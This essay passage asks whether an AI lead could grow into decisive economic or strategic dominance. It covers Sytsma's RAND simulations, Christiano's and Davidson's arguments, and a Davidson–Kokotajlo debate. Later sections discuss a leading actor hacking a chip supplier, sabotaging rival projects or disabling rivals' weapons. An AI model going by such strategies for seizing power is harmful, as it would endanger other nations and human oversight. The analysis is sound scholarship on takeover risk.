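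Computing power could separate companies that automate on the same day with equally good AI. If their numbers of chips stay fixed, a company with five times as many as its rival can do five times as much automated research. Suppose r is 1, both start at the same level, and the leader's software doubles in a year. Without copying, the follower needs five years to reach that level, so the leader gains a four-year lead. The United States had roughly a fivefold advantage in computing power over China in the estimate by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. However, experiments may not speed up in proportion to chips, and followers do copy.

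Money can also widen leads, because a small laboratory would struggle to give its staff as much AI help as a large company can. In the November figures, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the median rate, a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000 per researcher, though a large company pays less than list price for its own models.

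Companies could also choose to slow down. On the weekend that OpenAI published its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, well enough to keep scaling at full speed. A leader that paused alone for three months would lose a three-month lead, whatever the value of r. If every company halved its speed on the same day, the follower would need six months instead of three to reach the position the leader held that day, and the ratio between them would initially stay the same.

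## Whether a lead in AI becomes a lead in the whole economy

An AI company can be far ahead of every rival and still be tiny compared with the world economy. In the discussion Katja Grace hosted, Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold gain in productivity, which would turn $1 billion into $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of world output in 2014. A 1,000-fold gain would give the team $1 trillion, which he pointed out is less than the world's armed forces have.

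The leading companies are much bigger now. Anthropic is spending almost $40 billion a year on computing, so a 250-fold gain would take it to $10 trillion. But Christiano's objections still apply, because the company would have to out-research the rest of the world combined while resisting pressure to sell its technology.

A company's share of the world's wealth could also jump because people suddenly value what it owns. In Christiano's example, AI research capacity goes from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, and a company's share of the total rises from 0.01% to 90% without any extra production. He thought this would matter only if the change was fast and few people saw it coming, since with enough warning others could buy or build the same resource. He considered it fairly unlikely. Investors have since had years to notice that AI research is valuable, but a sudden improvement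 in what it can achieve might still surprise them.

### Four gaps between a leader and a follower

A lead could also spread through the economy over many years, if early profits pay for the next round of growth. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Tobias Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models this process for two economic blocs. Sytsma defines a "decisive economic advantage" as one that reinforces itself and leaves the follower unable to restore the balance in time. The term covers the leader's resources, not whether the leader would use them to dominate anyone.

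The model tracks the gap between the blocs in technology (how good each bloc's AI is), deployment (how widely its economy uses AI) and hardware (its chips, data centres and power supply). If investment adjusts slowly, the model also tracks the gap in ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader's level is twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is a hundred times the follower's.

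The leader starts with a temporary advantage in technology, deployment and hardware. After this advantage fades, the gaps change as follows, where y is the gap in income per person.

| Gap | Change per year | What widens it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, x | ax + βz | Learning from use (β); better AI speeding up AI research, if a is positive | Copying and the follower's own research, if a is negative |
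| Deployment, z | ρx + bz − τ(z − h) | Better AI is worth using more widely (ρ) | Imitation and saturation (b is negative); shortage of hardware (τ) |
| Hardware, h | μy + ch | Extra income pays for more data centres (μ) | The follower builds its own (c is negative) |
| Capital, k | δ(y − k) | Extra income pays for more investment | Old equipment wears out |

The τ term applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. In that case h also replaces z in the technology equation, because a bloc learns only from the AI it can run. The income gap is 0.3k + 0.7(x + z). If investment adjusts fast, k rises at once to x + z, and the income gap is also x + z.

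### When the gaps close and when they widen

If both blocs have enough hardware, the gaps close only when a + b is below zero and ab, the product of the two damping forces, is greater than βρ, the product of the two feedbacks. If a and b are both −0.2, each gap would shrink by about 18% a year without the feedbacks, and ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the gaps close. A twofold income lead, split equally between technology and deployment, then falls to 1.3-fold in ten years. If β and ρ are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the same lead grows to 6.6-fold over the same period. Use improves the technology and better technology encourages more use, a loop that Sytsma calls a development flywheel.

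Hardware shortages slow the flywheel but allow another loop to take over, in which the leader spends its extra income on data centres, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. With fast investment, and with a and c + μ both negative, the gaps widen if βμ is greater than a(c + μ). When a and c are both −0.2 and β is 0.9, the outcome depends on μ. If μ is 0.1, which Sytsma equates with spending about 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, βμ is 0.09 and a(c + μ) is 0.02, so the gaps widen. If μ is 0.003, which is closer to current world spending, βμ is 0.0027 and a(c + μ) is 0.039, so the gaps close. A chip shortage can therefore protect the leader, because the poorer bloc can't afford to build enough data centres to overcome it.

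In an intelligence explosion, a is positive, meaning that a technology gap increases its own growth. Since b is always negative, ab is then negative and can't exceed βρ, so the gaps must widen. Sytsma therefore finds that an intelligence explosion is sufficient for a decisive economic advantage. It isn't necessary, because the flywheel and the hardware loop can both widen the gaps even when a is negative and technology leaks steadily to the follower.

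### What 4,000 simulated races showed

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied a from −0.30 to 0.50, b from −0.36 to −0.09 and c from −0.37 to −0.10. The learning parameters β and ρ varied from 0 to 1, μ from 0.003 to 0.1, and τ from 0.1 to 0.9. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment was either fast or slow.

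The blocs were converging in about 21% of the runs. In 51%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The remaining 28% also count as decisive advantages because the gap was still widening, but after twenty years the leader's income in these runs was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, a gap that exists between many pairs of rich countries today.

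| Mechanism | Runs reaching a hundredfold gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion present | 1,942 | About 10 years |
| Reinvestment in hardware | 80 | About 14.5 years, with the flywheel runs |
| Development flywheel alone | 2 | |

The median times come from a shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, in which some explosions took only three years. The flywheel rarely worked alone because growing deployment soon used up the available hardware. Reinvestment then became the main loop.

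A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46% of runs after a three-month head start and in 62% after a two-year one. About 20% of runs converged in both cases. In this model, the feedbacks determine whether the first lead grows, and the size of that lead affects how soon it becomes overwhelming.

The 51% is a share of the model's runs, not a probability, and it depends on the range chosen for a. Sytsma drew a evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in, and all of those diverge under the model's equations. Roughly 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6% of the others. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap far below 51%.

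### What the follower could do about it

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, letting the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the leader's research and building. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on access. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20.

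| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an explosion and 6.9 years without one. Starting earlier helped, and strong denial worked against explosions about a quarter of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small.

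Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results with an explosion fit this conclusion better than his results without one. Without an explosion, a moderate delay made strong denial only slightly less effective, and at a fivefold gap strong denial succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

The poor results against explosions also follow partly from how he defined the policies. Strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, while *a* can be as high as 0.5 in these runs, so the feedback usually stays positive. A treaty or sabotage that stopped the leader's automated research altogether might work much better, but the simulations don't include either.

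### How much depends on the assumptions

The most important assumption is that a stays the same for twenty years. In technology alone, a lead of 22% (a gap of 0.2) grows past a hundredfold in a little over six years if a stays at 0.5. If a instead drops to −0.2 after two years because software has become hard to improve, the lead peaks at 1.7-fold and is below 2% eighteen years later.

A follower may also catch up faster when there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that if the damping forces grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would settle at some very large size instead of growing forever. The gap in Gan's model also settles.

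His upper limit for a is also questionable. He starts from an estimate that AI software improves as much every six months as if computing power had doubled, assumes that automated research makes the leader four times as fast, and counts an eighth of the extra speed as a lasting advantage. This gives a difference in growth rates of about 0.5 a year, which would multiply the leader's technological advantage by about 1.65 every year. But the model multiplies a by the existing gap, so by the time the leader's technology is a hundred times better, its advantage is growing tenfold a year. Large leads therefore grow much faster than the original estimate implies, while small ones grow more slowly.

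Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that a lead in deployment matters less while people still do much of the work. If AI contributes as much labour as people do, a bloc with 10% more AI has only about 5% more effective labour. This effect disappears as AI takes over, so he expects the blocs to diverge more slowly, but not necessarily by less. That reasoning holds only if AI is a fairly good substitute for human labour. If production depends on some tasks that only people can do, each extra AI worker adds less and less, and a lead in deployment eventually stops mattering.

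The model has only two blocs, so no third country can sell chips to both sides, join the follower or share research with it. The model also leaves out most trade, the main way a larger world economy could limit the leader.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's 2025 essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson expects growth to accelerate once AI and robots can do all human work, because an economy could then use its output to make more workers. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, so when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead and its economy is 128 times as large.

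Trade changes which group pulls ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely and had the same technology, together they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to pull ahead through growth alone. He thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, and that the United States and its allies together already have it.

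A country with more than half of world output would still depend on foreign suppliers, especially for computer chips. Davidson imagines that trade ends suddenly and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of world output, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would recover in about nineteen months. Threatening to end trade might also win it better terms without having to follow through. This answers part of Hanson's case against self-sufficiency, but only for a leader that is already growing extremely fast.

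Davidson considers copying a much more serious obstacle. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German manufacturer might use an American AI to learn how to build robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading. He thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies shut out authoritarian countries.

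A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim something others could not claim later. One example is the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the energy available in space, and would keep that share after other countries had caught up in technology.

The leader might still be unable to dominate a country with nuclear weapons. In an exchange that Davidson posted below the essay, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country that controlled space would still decide the long-run future, and that a large enough technological lead might eventually let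 a country disable its rivals' weapons.

### Whether a six-month lead would be enough

Kokotajlo thought Davidson had overestimated how much effort a leader would need. In the comments on Forethought's essay, he returned to his argument that copying may not speed up along with research. If AI made one country's progress a hundred times as fast, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer, because AIs would replace the people who now know the secrets.

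Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since copiers would have similar AI help and more clues to work from. He was assuming that other countries would also have powerful AI, perhaps six months behind. But Kokotajlo thought that during an explosion like the one in *AI 2027*, six-month-old AI would be about a hundred times slower at research. Davidson largely accepted this, and estimated that six months would mean about a millionfold difference in effective computing power, perhaps equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Copying might well be too slow to close such a gap.

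Davidson expected the explosion in software to level off. He thought that six months later the followers would have AI about as good as the leader's, and if robots and factories still had years of growth ahead, the followers could use those years to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the growth of software and industry to overlap. He thought the leader would own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before its rivals' AI was good enough to compete. Davidson agreed that in that case the leader could outgrow everyone else.

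The smaller the leader's economy is at the start, the faster its industry would have to grow. The table shows how quickly the leader's physical capital would need to double to reach half of the world's total in six months, if everyone else's stayed the same. It assumes that each country's share of capital equals its share of output, and uses Davidson's figure of $400 trillion for the world's capital.

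| Leader | Starting share | Doublings needed | Required doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
| China | 20% | 2 | 3 months |
| Israel | 0.5% | 7.6 | 24 days |
| Company with $1 trillion of capital | 0.25% | 8.6 | 21 days |
| Company with $250 billion of capital | 0.06% | 10.6 | 17 days |

Davidson first estimated that physical capital would double in about a year once AI could do all human work. At that rate, the United States' share of the world economy would rise from 25% to only 32% in six months. He later found doubling times of a few months more plausible, because AI would be far more capable by the end of a software explosion than at the beginning. He still thought it unlikely that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Kokotajlo was more confident, arguing that even Israel might do so if it had a six-month lead and nobody attacked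 or blockaded it. He conceded that the example was strained, since the United States has so many more chips that it would probably catch up in software first.

Kokotajlo's best argument for such rapid growth was nanotechnology. He put the chance at between 5% and 50% that superintelligent AIs could design and build self-copying nanomachines within three months by running experiments in thousands of laboratories at once. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5%. Current work on proteins and on placing atoms suggests that, to succeed that quickly, AI would have to remove a great many experimental steps as well as the design work.

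Other companies could also slow the leader by demanding a large share of the profits. Davidson's example was ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. It could refuse a poor offer and wait six months for the next AI company. Kokotajlo thought the leader could hack ASML, buy it or hire away its staff and suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because some of the knowledge is on computers with no internet connection and some is only in people's heads. Rebuilding the factories would take months even for a superintelligent AI, which would use up much of the lead.

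The leader might instead spend its six months keeping others from catching up. Kokotajlo expected it to look for ways to delay rival projects, through political manoeuvres or sabotage, while its own industry grew. Davidson thought this was probably Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because ASML can wait six months for a second buyer but has much less bargaining power if no second buyer will appear for years.
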